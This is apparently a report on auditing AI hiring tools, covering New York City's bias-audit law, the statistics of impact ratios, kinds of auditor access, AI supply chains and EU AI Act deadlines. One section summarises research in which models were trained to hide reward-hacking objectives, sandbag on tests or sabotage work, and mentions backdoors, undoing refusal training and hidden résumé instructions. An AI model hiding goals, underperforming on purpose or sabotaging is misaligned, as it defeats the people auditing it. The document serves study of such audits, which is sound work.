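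Dividing and multiplying 0.75 by e^(1.96 × 0.098), or about 1.21, gives a 95% interval of about 0.62 to 0.91. Intervals calculated this way contain the true ratio in about 95% of samples.

This interval lies entirely below 1, so the auditor has good evidence that the tool selects women less often than men. But it includes values on both sides of the 0.8 benchmark, such as 0.65 and 0.88, so the auditor can't tell whether the tool meets it. With ten times as many applicants and the same selection rates, the interval would shrink to about 0.71 to 0.797, and the auditor could conclude, narrowly, that the true ratio is below 0.8.

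The problem is much worse for small groups. In one of DCWP's worked examples, the tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, which gives a ratio of 0.789. One more selection would have raised it to 0.90. The rule lets the auditor leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, as this one does, as long as the summary gives the group's numbers and the reason for the exclusion.

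Local Law 144 sets no pass mark, so even a clear result below 0.8 would not oblige the employer to stop using the tool. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a list of questions and answers for employers, confirms this. Other laws against discrimination still apply, and a low ratio could cause an employer serious trouble under them.

### Whose data the auditor may use

Few employers screen 20,000 people a year, so the obvious way to get more data is to pool it from several customers of the same product. The city allows this within limits. The auditor must normally use historical data, meaning data from real use of the tool, which can come from one or more employers. Test data, meaning any other data, is acceptable only if there is too little historical data for a "statistically significant" audit. DCWP illustrates the rule with three cases.

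| The employer's position | Its own data alone | Data pooled from several employers | Test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has never used the tool | Not available | Allowed | Allowed |
| Has used it for 6 months and has too little data | Not enough | Allowed if it contributes its own data | Allowed |
| Has used it for 3 years and has enough data | Allowed | Allowed if it contributes its own data | Not allowed |

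An employer buying the hiring software could therefore start with an audit based wholly on other companies' applicants. At the next yearly audit it would have to hand over its own records, but these might barely affect the pooled result. If the pool contained 10,000 men and 10,000 women, and the tool selected 2,000 of the men and 1,900 of the women, the ratio of women's selection rate to men's would be 0.95. The employer might have contributed 100 men and 100 women, of whom the tool selected 20 men and 10 women, a ratio of 0.5. With so few people, that lower ratio could be due to chance or to a serious problem with the employer's job descriptions, but it would not be visible in the pooled figure. DCWP does not require the companies in a pool to be hiring for the same kind of job.

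The city has set no threshold for statistical significance and no requirements for test data beyond an explanation of where it came from. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) examined every audit under the law that they could find. About 75% of the audit reports used historical data and 16% used test data. The researchers could not tell which kind the remaining 9% used. Some of the test data had little connection with hiring. In one case, a random number generator produced the applicants' scores, which would give every group similar results however biased the real tool was.

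Several employers published audits of tools from the vendor HireVue with many identical figures, apparently from the same underlying analysis. This pooling may be legal, but it often made it impossible to tell how much of an employer's own data an audit contained.

Missing information about applicants also makes audit results less certain. Many people decline to state their race or sex, and the city forbids auditors to infer it. Gerchick and colleagues found missing data in 83% of audits and calculated how much it could change the results. If *s* of a group's *n* known applicants were selected, and the race or sex of *x* other applicants is unknown, the group's true selection rate lies between *s*/(*n* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*)/(*n* + *x*). Both bounds assume that all the unknown applicants belonged to the group, but the lower assumes they were all rejected and the upper that they were all selected.

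In the example with 150 of 1,000 women selected, adding 100 applicants of unknown sex could put the rate for women as low as 13.6%, if all 100 were women and none were selected, or as high as 22.7%, if all 100 were women and all were selected. Compared with the men's 20%, the ratio could be between 0.68 and 1.14, before allowing for chance. Across the published audits that disclosed the number of unknown applicants, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 under the same assumption, which the researchers acknowledge is extreme. When they assumed instead that the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the figure fell to 28%.

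All these duties fall on the employer. The application vendor may commission an audit and gather the data, and many employers will depend on it to do so, but DCWP does not hold the vendor responsible. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (Sharma and Molamohammadi, 2026) says that vendors can decline to take part by citing trade secrets. It also points out that the law leaves unclear what counts as "the tool" when a product combines a résumé reader, a ranking model and a cut-off score, and whether updating one of them requires a new audit. If the platform vendor replaced its language model a month after the audit, the employer might go on displaying ratios for a model that is no longer in use.

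### Whether employers comply

The city may be about to enforce the law more firmly. In *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a client alert from November, the law firm WilmerHale expects "more aggressive and sophisticated" enforcement by DCWP generally. It points to a new commissioner, a larger budget and a new research and analytics division, and advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. But DCWP has many other duties, from junk fees to subscriptions, and the forecast is not evidence that employers have started to comply.

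In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of DCWP's work on the law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the review called enforcement "ineffective", although penalties can reach $1,500 per violation per day. An IT company's blog post, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, reports second-hand that DCWP checked 32 companies and flagged one problem, where the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17. The city had also received only two complaints in two years, but this is weak evidence that employers are complying, since applicants can hardly complain about a tool they don't know exists.

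Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that DCWP has promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations. They write for DCI Consulting Group, which carries out bias audits under the law and stands to gain from stricter enforcement.

Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for published audits, because the city keeps no central list. By early November 2024 they had found 116 audits in 44 reports, from 31 organisations. These covered about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, although more than 98% of those companies use applicant tracking software, according to an industry report. The law requires yearly audits, but only 13 of the 25 reports they found from 2023 had a follow-up in 2024. Of the 116 audits, 62% did not identify the job, and 86% did not give the date the employer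 began using the tool, which the law requires.

Fifty-three percent of the audits contained at least one ratio below 0.8. This is compatible with an earlier study, *Null Compliance* (2024), which found that 96% of the 386 ratios it collected were above 0.8. Those ratios came from 13 audit reports, or about 30 per report, so a 4% rate of low ratios averages slightly more than one per report. With that many comparisons, some of them between tiny groups, a low ratio will sometimes appear by chance.

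Only about 5% of the employers checked in *Null Compliance* had posted an audit, but some of the others may have been exempt. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Employers decide for themselves whether their use meets this test, and they don't have to publish their decision. An employer that considers its software merely advisory can post nothing, so an outsider can't tell from its website whether it is exempt or breaking the law.

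## What each level of access lets an auditor find out

An outsider who checks an employer's website for an audit notice has almost no access to the hiring software. An auditor who can submit test résumés has more, and one who can examine the language model and interview its developers has more still. For each of six kinds of access, the table lists one question an auditor can answer and one that remains open.

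| Access | Question it can answer | Question it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Public product | Do two equally qualified invented applicants get the same reply? | Did the model, the cut-off score or the recruiter cause the difference? |
| Programming interface | How often does changing the name change the score? | Is there a rare fault that no test happened to trigger? |
| Fine-tuning (training the model further) | Does the model have abilities that ordinary queries don't bring out? | Does it use them when scoring résumés? |
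| Model internals | Does the model distinguish men from women when the résumé has no name? | What do recruiters do with the score? |
| Training data | Did the model learn from past hiring decisions that favoured men? | How much did those decisions affect its behaviour? |
| Staff and governance records | Did anyone know about a fault and release the product anyway? | How does the product behave today? |

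An auditor can have one kind of access without the kinds above it. The employer might open its records and let the auditor interview every recruiter, while the platform vendor refuses to provide even a test account.

Many auditors use terms from software testing instead. White-box access means full access to a model's internals, and grey-box access is anything between that and black-box access. The term "grey-box" is vague. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) uses it for a partial view of the internals. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) applies it to a company that deploys someone else's model and has the logs and system prompts but not the parameters or training data, like the application vendor in the hiring example. A report that mentions grey-box access should therefore list what the auditor could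 see.

### Testing the public product

Anyone can test a public product by using it. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Technical methods for regulatory inspection of algorithmic systems* (2021) describes several ways to do this on social media, two of which would also work for hiring. In a sock-puppet audit of a hiring system, the auditor invents applicants and records how the system treats them. In a crowd-sourced audit, real applicants report what they see. Invented applicants only approximate real ones, but real applicants differ in so many ways that it is hard to tell what caused a rejection.

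Both methods test every layer at once, including the recruiters, which is useful if the criterion concerns who gets an interview. However, the auditor sees only an invitation or a rejection, perhaps weeks later, and could hardly send one employer thousands of invented applications.

### Testing through a programming interface

A programming interface lets the auditor's own software send inputs and collect outputs. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* gives several reasons for making this black-box access the minimum for an audit. An auditor can test situations that have not come up yet, such as a kind of job the employer plans to advertise next year. The same tests work whatever the model's design, so the auditor can repeat them after an update and compare the results.

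The paper also considers the results guaranteed to match the system's behaviour in practice, but this holds only if the auditor tests the configuration that customers use. Brundage and colleagues note that behaviour can change while the model stays the same, for example because of a new system prompt, a relaxed filter or different routing of requests at different times of day. An auditor of the hiring software could easily test the wrong configuration by buying an account with the platform vendor and sending résumés straight to the model, which would leave out the application vendor's prompt and ranking rules. A test account on the screening product is better, as long as the platform serves the model it advertises, which must be checked separately.

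### What 3,000 queries without a failure can show

Suppose the auditor submits 3,000 résumés from qualified nurses, and the software never overlooks a nursing licence. The true failure rate may still be above zero. If the software overlooks a licence with probability *p*, and the queries are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰.

This chance falls to 5% when *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000), or about 0.001, so the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.1%. At any higher rate, the test would have had at least a 95% chance of catching a failure. But a rate of 0.1% would still mean about 1,000 failures in a million uses. Dividing 3 by the number of queries gives nearly the same bound. To rule out a rate above one in a million, an auditor would therefore need about 3 million queries without a failure.

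The calculation assumes that the test queries resemble real use. If the auditor wrote tidy one-page résumés and real applicants send scans and tables, the bound applies only to résumés like the auditor's. It also assumes that the queries are independent. Thirty résumés submitted 100 times each make 3,000 queries, but if the software treats each résumé the same way every time, the auditor has only 30 independent observations, and the bound is nearly 10%.

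An average failure rate is also of little use for predicting how often a system will fail when people look for failures on purpose. A random sample of résumés might contain no hidden line telling the model to give a high score, but such lines would spread quickly if applicants learned that they worked. A system may also behave differently during testing than in ordinary use, as Taylor, Black and colleagues note in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025).

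Queries cost money, and vendors often limit how many a customer can send. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) therefore treats data and computing power as part of an auditor's authority, alongside access to the model. With more of both, an auditor can test more widely and have more confidence in the findings.

### The case for going beyond queries

Casper and colleagues think black-box access is too weak for a rigorous audit. Auditors test the cases they think of, so they are likely to miss problems such as backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. A developer who knows the tests can also train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying fault.

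Queries reveal little about causes, either. If the hiring software refuses to score certain résumés, the auditor cannot tell whether the model or a filter in front of it is responsible. The software gives a few lines of reasons with each score, but Casper and colleagues cite research showing that language models' explanations tend not to reflect their actual reasoning. The auditor should test these reasons like any other output.

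Fine-tuning can reveal what a model is able to do but normally doesn't. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and researchers have almost entirely undone this training by fine-tuning on a small number of new examples. An auditor could use the same method to find out whether a model that declines to guess applicants' ethnicity can still guess it. This would not show that the model makes such guesses when it scores résumés.

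An auditor with access to a model's internals can study the numbers the model computes on the way to an answer. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might pander to users' political views. An auditor who finds no pandering in sample conversations could have missed it. There would be stronger evidence that the model doesn't pander if a classifier could not predict from the internal numbers whether the user was conservative or liberal. An auditor of the hiring software could likewise remove the names from résumés and check whether the model still distinguishes men from women internally. If it does, the auditor would have to find out whether the distinction affects the score.

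Auditors with access to a model's internals can also calculate how small changes to an input would affect the output, and use this to find inputs that make the model fail. This is usually much faster than guessing. The advantage is smaller for language models, because text can only change by a whole word or character at a time, and Casper and colleagues acknowledge that prompts written by people are among the most effective attacks. Auditors can also develop an attack on a model with public parameters and then try it on a closed one.

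Training data can show where a fault came from. Researchers who examined widely used datasets found hateful and child-abuse-related content that others had overlooked. Auditors can also check whether the training data included their test questions, which would make the model look better than it is. But a model doesn't reproduce everything in its training data, so an auditor who found biased hiring decisions there would still need to test whether the model is biased.

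Talking to staff and reading governance records help an auditor judge how far to trust the other evidence. If an auditor learns in an interview that the team writing the safety documents was under pressure to meet a release date, they might check those documents more carefully. The developer's own test results can show which tests are still missing. Even full access to staff and code has limits. The Ada Lovelace Institute warns that individual engineers at large companies rarely understand how every part of the codebase works.

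In principle, an auditor with more access can find out at least as much, because someone with full access can still run every black-box test. How much the extra access helps in practice depends on the auditor's tools and skill, and researchers have begun to measure this.

### Searching a model for a hidden objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a language model to exploit flaws in how its training rewarded it, and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams of auditors then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three of them found the hidden objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

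Four attempts are too few to show which kinds of access matter most, and a team that knows the answer cannot repeat the challenge. Researchers at Anthropic therefore gave it to AI agents, which can start afresh each time. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (July 2025) reports that a single agent found the objective in 13% of attempts, and that combining the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. Tools for interpreting the model's internals and searching its training data were key to success, which supports the case for deeper access. However, the researchers had also used this challenge to develop the agent, so the success rates may not carry over to other models.

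Sheshadri and colleagues ran a much larger test and got a different result. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and an attempt counted as a success if any of the agent's ten guesses was right. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of attempts with ordinary chat alone. The best tool, which raised the success rate to 58%, used a second model to write many different passages for the tested model to continue. It needed no access to the tested model's internals, and no tool that used them did as well. On the models hardest to audit, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points.

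Access to internals may still be useful despite these results. The agent often had good evidence but failed to draw the right conclusion from it, and it ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that newer ones outperform. The best black-box tool also required sending text without the usual chat format, which a commercial interface may not allow, so an auditor might have to ask the vendor for this access.

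Fine-tuning made a modest difference in the game that Taylor and colleagues organised. One team prepared five models and trained some of them to underperform on tests, and another team had to work out which. The auditors classified only one model correctly without fine-tuning and two with it, which was still worse than chance. Fine-tuning restored the full abilities of the underperforming models, but it also improved some of the others, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been trained to underperform. The experiment involved one team of auditors and few models, so it cannot give reliable detection rates.

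Auditors have done better with models that make no attempt to hide. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic and mixed them with two harmless ones. An AI agent tested all five in simulated conversations. A researcher who read the most suspicious conversations identified every model correctly within two hours.

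The agent's own report and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had recorded clear evidence against the other two, but it went unnoticed among thousands of conversations. Similarly, in the hiring audit, a few applicants could lose 20 points because of their names even if changing the name made no difference to the average score, so the auditor should also read the pairs of résumés with the largest score differences.

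### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves. They designed the levels for audits of frontier AI companies, whose models are no more than a year behind the state of the art.

| Level | Duration | Access required | What the audit could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model, with safety filters on or off; some internal documents | Differences between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
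| 2. Moderate | Months at least | Part of the internals; samples of training logs and data; incident records; interviews across the company | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample; sophisticated fraud |
| 3. High | Several years | All models and training data; authority to examine any system or decision | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
| 4. Very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records; hardware checks; unannounced inspections; several independent teams | Entirely new methods of evasion |

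They recommend level 1 as the minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026 they considered levels 3 and 4 not yet feasible, either technically or organisationally. They thought level 3 might be ready in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027, but only if significant investment began soon.

At level 1, the auditor largely trusts the company's statements, and Brundage and colleagues concede that some other fields would not call this an audit. The auditor can say that a few weeks of testing found no evidence of a dangerous ability, but not that the company's safety practices are sound. At level 2, the auditor repeats some of the company's own tests and checks that customers get the same model, but the conclusion still depends on the company not actively deceiving the auditor. A level 4 audit is meant to work even when a well-funded company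 is trying to cheat.

Audits that provide more assurance cost more. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that a level 1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and a level 2 audit $1 million or more. Levels 3 and 4 could cost several million dollars a year. Few employers could pay this to check their hiring software. Such an audit also would not tell them everything they want to know, because an auditor could examine the platform vendor's safety and security for months without testing the hiring software on any résumés.

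### Why vendors limit access

Vendors worry that an auditor will leak a model or lose control of it. In 2023 Meta shared its LLaMA model with approved researchers, and the full model ended up on BitTorrent, a public file-sharing network. Details of how a company trains its models are also trade secrets. Privacy law restricts access to some datasets, and the application vendor's records contain real people's résumés.

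Even ordinary queries carry some risk, because a competitor can train its own model on the answers. OpenAI said in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek might have done this with OpenAI's models.

Vendors also have an interest in avoiding scrutiny. Casper and colleagues report that Google, while lobbying the European Union in 2021, claimed there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than access to its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. They call the claim unsubstantiated.

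*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) reports that some frontier companies have let outside evaluators go beyond basic queries by fine-tuning models and seeing the probabilities behind each word of output. But none appears to have disclosed more than minimal information about training data, or to have given evaluators longer than 20 business days, the minimum under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

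### Matching access to risk

The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank, has tried to make these decisions more systematic. For *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) consulted 39 experts, including staff from AI companies, evaluators and security specialists. Google supported the project. The resulting Access–Risk Matrix pairs kinds of access with risks such as theft, tampering and accidental exposure, and rates most combinations low, medium or high. A high rating means an attack would be significantly harder without that kind of access.

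Every kind of access in the matrix carries some risk, but queries and evaluation results carry the least overall. The riskiest is "write" access, which lets someone change the model's parameters, including by fine-tuning. Stolen passwords and accounts that stay open after an audit make the other risks worse, so Hurel and colleagues recommend that auditors' credentials expire automatically. They describe the ratings as indicative, and some of the threats are hypothetical. OpenAI has let customers fine-tune GPT-3.5, which suggests that vendors can manage the risk of write access when they have a commercial reason to.

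The matrix rates the danger of granting access, which an auditor has to weigh against what the access would reveal. An auditor can test whether names affect scores using only queries, so an application vendor would have a weak case for refusing a test account on security grounds. Access to the model's parameters would be harder to justify, at least until the queries had found a bias that nobody could explain.

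Auditors can sometimes examine a model without taking a copy. Casper and colleagues suggest letting them run their tools remotely on the vendor's servers, or work at its offices under confidentiality agreements. International inspectors already visit nuclear facilities on a similar basis. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried software that protects both the model and the auditor's tests, but Brundage and colleagues report that the trials covered only small systems not in commercial use. An auditor working for a single employer is unlikely to get such access from a platform vendor, though a regulator might.

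## Who holds the information when a system is built on a platform

If a platform vendor refuses an auditor's request, the application vendor or the employer may still have part of what the auditor needs. The auditor has to know which companies contributed to the system, and how much each can see of the others' work, to decide whom to ask.

### A map of who depends on whom

*AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) represents such a system as a directed graph, a diagram of points (nodes) joined by arrows (edges). Each node is a component, such as a dataset or a model, labelled with the organisation that owns it. Each edge runs from one component to another built from it. A component's parents are the components directly upstream of it, and its ancestors are all the components upstream of it.

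Suppose the application vendor in the hiring example buys its résumé reader from a fourth company. Suppose also that this reader and the platform vendor's hosted model are both adaptations of the same base model, a general language model that either company could license. The graph then has two branches:

- base model → hosted model → screening software → employer's shortlist
- base model → résumé reader → screening software → employer's shortlist

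Hopkins and colleagues point out that a builder normally knows a component's parents, sometimes knows its grandparents, and rarely knows the whole graph. They write *m* for the number of steps upstream that the builder can see. If *m* = 1, the application vendor sees a hosted model and a résumé reader as unrelated products. It might use one to check the other and take their agreement as a sign that a résumé has been interpreted correctly. But both could misinterpret a Polish nursing diploma in the same way, because they inherited the mistake from the same base model. Hopkins and colleagues call this connection a hidden interaction. The application vendor would discover it with *m* = 2, while the employer, one step further downstream, would need *m* = 3.

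The graph also shows who can repair a fault. If an update to the hosted model made it undervalue part-time work, the application vendor could rewrite its system prompt, but perhaps no prompt would restore the old behaviour. Even good decisions by the base model's developer don't settle how the finished product behaves. Hopkins and colleagues studied base models that were trained to meet a fairness condition and then fine-tuned by other developers. The later developers could undo the condition, but doing so made them do somewhat worse on their other aims. The hiring software uses a prompt instead of fine-tuning, so this result doesn't apply to it directly, but the result is a reason not to accept a bias test of the base model as a test of the product.

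Hopkins and colleagues assumed the limited view in their model and did not survey companies about how far upstream they can see. A reasonable guess for the hiring example follows.

| Party | What it knows | What it cannot know without help |
|---|---|---|
| Platform vendor | How it adapted the model, when it changed it, and its own filters and instructions | Whether the applicants were qualified, and who got the job |
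| Résumé-reader company | Which layouts and languages its reader handles badly | How the scoring model treats the resulting text |
| Application vendor | Its system prompt, code and ranking rules, and the model it requested | What the model learned from, whether the platform has changed it, and how recruiters use the scores |
| Employer | The job's requirements, the cut-off score, the interviews and the hires | The system prompt, the model version, and which supplier caused a fault |
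| Job site | Who saw the advertisement and applied through the site | How the employer's software scored them |
| Applicant | Their own qualifications and the outcome | Whether software scored them, and how similar applicants fared |

In their study of hiring supply chains, which also covers New York's law, Sharma and Molamohammadi note that the job sites LinkedIn and Indeed control applicant data that employers need for required audits, but the sites have no obligation to share it.

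### Outsourcing in the Dutch government

Dutch auditors have found organisations that knew very little about algorithms they were responsible for. In the Netherlands Court of Audit's first audit of algorithms, published in 2021, one ministry had no information about the quality of an algorithm it had outsourced and referred the auditors to the supplier. The government had no list of basic requirements for algorithms, so the Court wrote one that year with the help of many government organisations. The Court's *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022) examined systems at nine public bodies, including one that matches traffic fines to addresses and one that helps award housing benefits.

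Three of the nine algorithms in the 2022 audit met all the requirements. The Court chose systems partly for their risk and their effect on the public, so the result is not an estimate of the failure rate across the government. One of the three that passed helps decide whether people are medically fit to drive, so a system with serious consequences can meet the requirements.

Two of the organisations that failed, the Justice Ministry's migration directorate and the National Office for Identity Data, had outsourced both the development and the management of their algorithms without agreeing who was responsible for what. The identity office used an algorithm to assess the quality of passport photographs, but could not independently verify that it did so correctly. The Court warned that this could lead to discrimination. An algorithm might, for instance, reject more photographs of people with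 dark skin. The office could have checked for this without the source code by submitting photographs of many different people and comparing the results, provided that the supplier allowed it to run tests.

Some failures did not come from outsourcing. The police did not check their crime-forecasting system for bias, and six of the nine organisations did not know which staff had access to the algorithm and its data. An employer could have the same problem with its own recruiters' accounts, however good its vendors are.

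The Netherlands Court of Audit recommended that public bodies document their agreements with outside suppliers and continuously monitor compliance. It did not consider switching off an algorithm a safe alternative. It found that when the Social Insurance Bank stopped using one that assessed applications for personal care budgets, staff had more manual work and received fewer warnings of possible misuse.

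### When no single component is at fault

Information can also be missing because no party has tested the components together. Sharma and Molamohammadi reviewed research on AI hiring from three academic databases and analysed the EU AI Act and the hiring rules of New York City and Colorado. They describe a résumé reader, a ranking algorithm and a cut-off score that look unbiased separately but discriminate when combined.

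Suppose men's and women's scores both average 60 and follow a bell curve, but the standard deviation, a measure of spread, is 10 points for men and 8 for women. The application vendor can truthfully report equal average scores. The employer sets a cut-off of 75 for everyone, which is 1.5 standard deviations above the average for men and 1.875 for women, so about 6.7% of men pass and only 3.0% of women. With a cut-off of 60, half of each group would pass. The vendor and the employer can each blame the other's part of the system, and an auditor who examines only one of the two companies will not find the problem.

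Different definitions of fairness can cause similar trouble. One supplier might remove any mention of sex from résumés, another might aim for equal selection rates, and the employer might check the four-fifths rule. Each could then claim to be fair by its own definition. Sharma and Molamohammadi therefore want vendors to disclose which definition each component uses, and auditors to test components separately and together.

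They also describe a mismatch between responsibility and control. An employer may be legally responsible for discrimination but unable to change the model, while the vendor, who can change the model, cannot change the employer's settings. This is a persuasive account of how contracts and laws divide the work. However, the study measured no hiring systems, so it does not show how often combined components discriminate. They also go too far in claiming that no single actor could see enough to audit the whole system, even with everyone's full cooperation. An auditor with a test account and the employer's records could find the disparity in the calculation above, then try different cut-offs to discover its cause. Tracing a fault back into the model's training would be much harder.

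### Instructions that nobody sees in full

A language model may receive instructions from the platform vendor, then a system prompt from the application vendor, and finally the user's message. The model normally gives priority to the earlier instructions. Neumann, Zafar and colleagues point out in *Position is Power* (2025) that each party usually sees only its own contribution. If the system's scores are biased, the application vendor cannot tell whether the cause is its own prompt, the platform's instructions or both.

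Neumann and colleagues tested whether it matters which layer contains a piece of information. They used six commercial models released in 2024 by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and 50 descriptions of people, such as "Christian" or "union leader". In one condition the description of the user was in the system prompt, and in another it was in the user's own message. The task was the same in both, but only the system prompt also included an instruction to answer in a way that stayed true to the user's identity.

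In the first experiment, each model wrote 200-word descriptions of all 50 groups for each kind of user. A separate program scored how negative the descriptions were, and the researchers measured how much the score for each group varied with the user's identity. It varied more when the identity was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message. The difference was largest for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and almost absent for GPT-4o mini. Claude described centrists as people who often lack courage and conviction when the system prompt identified the user as a nationalist, but described them neutrally when the same information was in the user's message.

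The second experiment used 40 scenarios in which the model had to rank four cases by priority, for example patients waiting for an organ transplant. The researchers compared rankings using Kendall's τ. Four cases form six pairs, and without ties

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / 6.

Kendall's τ is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for exactly reversed ones. In one transplant scenario, Gemini 1.5 Pro ranked the patients A, C, B, D when the system prompt identified the user as Black, and A, B, C, D when the user's message did. Five of the six pairs of patients kept their order and one was reversed, so τ = (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. In five of the six models, stating the identity in the system prompt moved the rankings further from those given with no identity than stating it in the user's message did. When the prompts only hinted at the identity through tastes and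 habits, the larger models showed the opposite pattern.

These results show that a line in the system prompt can change a model's judgements. They don't show how much of the difference comes from position alone, since the extra instruction could explain some of it. They also don't show that a hiring tool is biased, because none of the scenarios involved hiring, the identities belonged to the user and not to the people being ranked, and the researchers did not judge which rankings were right. The models are also two years old. But an application vendor might well write "You are assisting a recruiter at a Catholic hospital" in its system prompt, and an auditor would need to see that line to know to run the same résumés with and without it.

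An auditor can't reliably get a model's instructions by asking the model for them. Neumann and colleagues found that Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service suggested a system prompt telling the model to decline such requests because its rules were confidential. The auditor has to get the instructions from the company that wrote them, and needs some right to ask for them.

### Rights that come from a contract

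A privately hired auditor usually has to get that right from a contract. The employer can write audit clauses into its agreement with the application vendor, but those clauses don't bind the platform vendor, which didn't sign the agreement. So the application vendor has to get matching promises from its own suppliers. If it signed a standard contract with a large platform years ago, it may have little power to get them.

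Sharma and Molamohammadi recommend that contracts between employers and vendors specify who will correct a fault, by when and at whose expense. Their recommendation, the Dutch Court's advice and the needs of the hiring audit together suggest five clauses.

| Clause | What it should cover | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Audit | A test account configured like a customer's, access to the system prompt, and the right to send an outside auditor | The vendor can refuse the résumé tests |
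| Suppliers | A duty on the application vendor to obtain similar rights from the platform vendor | Questions about the model stop at the application vendor |
| Notice of changes | Warning before a change of model, prompt, filter or ranking rule | The employer relies on an audit of a system it no longer uses |
| Retention | Old prompts, settings and version records, kept for as long as applicants can bring a claim | Nobody can reconstruct a disputed score |
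| Repair | Who must fix a fault, the deadline and who pays | The auditor proves a fault and every party waits for another to act |

Notice of changes also helps the employer interpret its own figures. Suppose the share of women reaching interviews falls in May. The cause could be a different mix of applicants or a new model, and Sharma and Molamohammadi point out that an employer often cannot tell which. If the employer knows the model changed on 3 May, it can resubmit its earlier test résumés and compare the scores.

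The model itself is the hardest part of the system to retain. An applicant rejected in March might complain in November, after the platform vendor has withdrawn the model. The application vendor can easily keep its old prompts, but it cannot keep a copy of a model it accessed only over the internet. The employer should ask before signing how long the platform keeps old versions available, and run any important tests before the platform withdraws a version.

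### What the EU AI Act requires, and from when

The law can also require companies to share information. The EU AI Act puts the strictest duties on high-risk systems, and the European Commission's *AI Act* page gives CV-sorting software for recruitment as an example. Under the Act, the provider is the company that develops such a system and puts it on the market. In the hiring example, the application vendor is the provider, the employer is the deployer, and the platform vendor is a third-party supplier.

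The current text of the European Commission's *Article 25* requires the provider and each supplier to make a written agreement specifying the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. Suppliers of free, open-source tools are exempt, but suppliers of general-purpose AI models are not. The application vendor would therefore need an agreement covering the language model, even if the model had an open licence, but perhaps not one covering an open-source résumé reader.

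If the employer instead skips the application vendor and uses a general-purpose chatbot to rank applicants, it gives the chatbot a high-risk purpose and so becomes the provider, with a provider's duties. The chatbot's original provider must then cooperate. Under amendments made in July 2026, this includes, where relevant, providing sufficient technical documentation, known limitations and ways the system fails, and targeted access for testing. But the original provider owes none of this if it clearly specified that its system was not to be changed into a high-risk one, and a sentence in the terms of use might be enough to do that.

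Article 25 does not repeat this list for ordinary suppliers, so the application vendor has to negotiate the details with the platform vendor. The article also gives no rights to an auditor working for the employer. The information goes to the provider, and a confidentiality clause could stop the provider from passing it on. According to Sharma and Molamohammadi's summary, employers' own duties as deployers include human oversight, monitoring outcomes and telling applicants that AI is screening them. An employer could reasonably cite these duties when asking the application vendor for information.

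Most of these duties do not apply yet. The dates below come from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, except the deadline for older models, which is in the legal text reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*.

| Date | What begins or falls due | Effect on the hiring example |
|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models | The developer of a new language model must comply |
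| 2 August 2026 | Enforcement of those duties | Regulators can act against a developer that does not comply |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for models already on the market before August 2025 | An older model behind the software must comply too |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses such as hiring | The duties of the application vendor and employer begin, including the written agreement with suppliers |

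In December 2026, an auditor of hiring software can expect some documentation about a recent model, because the duties already in force include informing companies that build on the model. The auditor cannot yet rely on Article 25 and needs a contract instead.

Lawmakers postponed the high-risk rules partly because the technical standards were late. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) says that the late standards, along with slow preparations by national authorities, had made compliance more burdensome than expected. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The standard on quality management appeared in October 2026, but the others for high-risk systems are still in development. Until they are ready, a vendor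 and an auditor can easily disagree about what information is "necessary".

### How far up the chain the duty reaches

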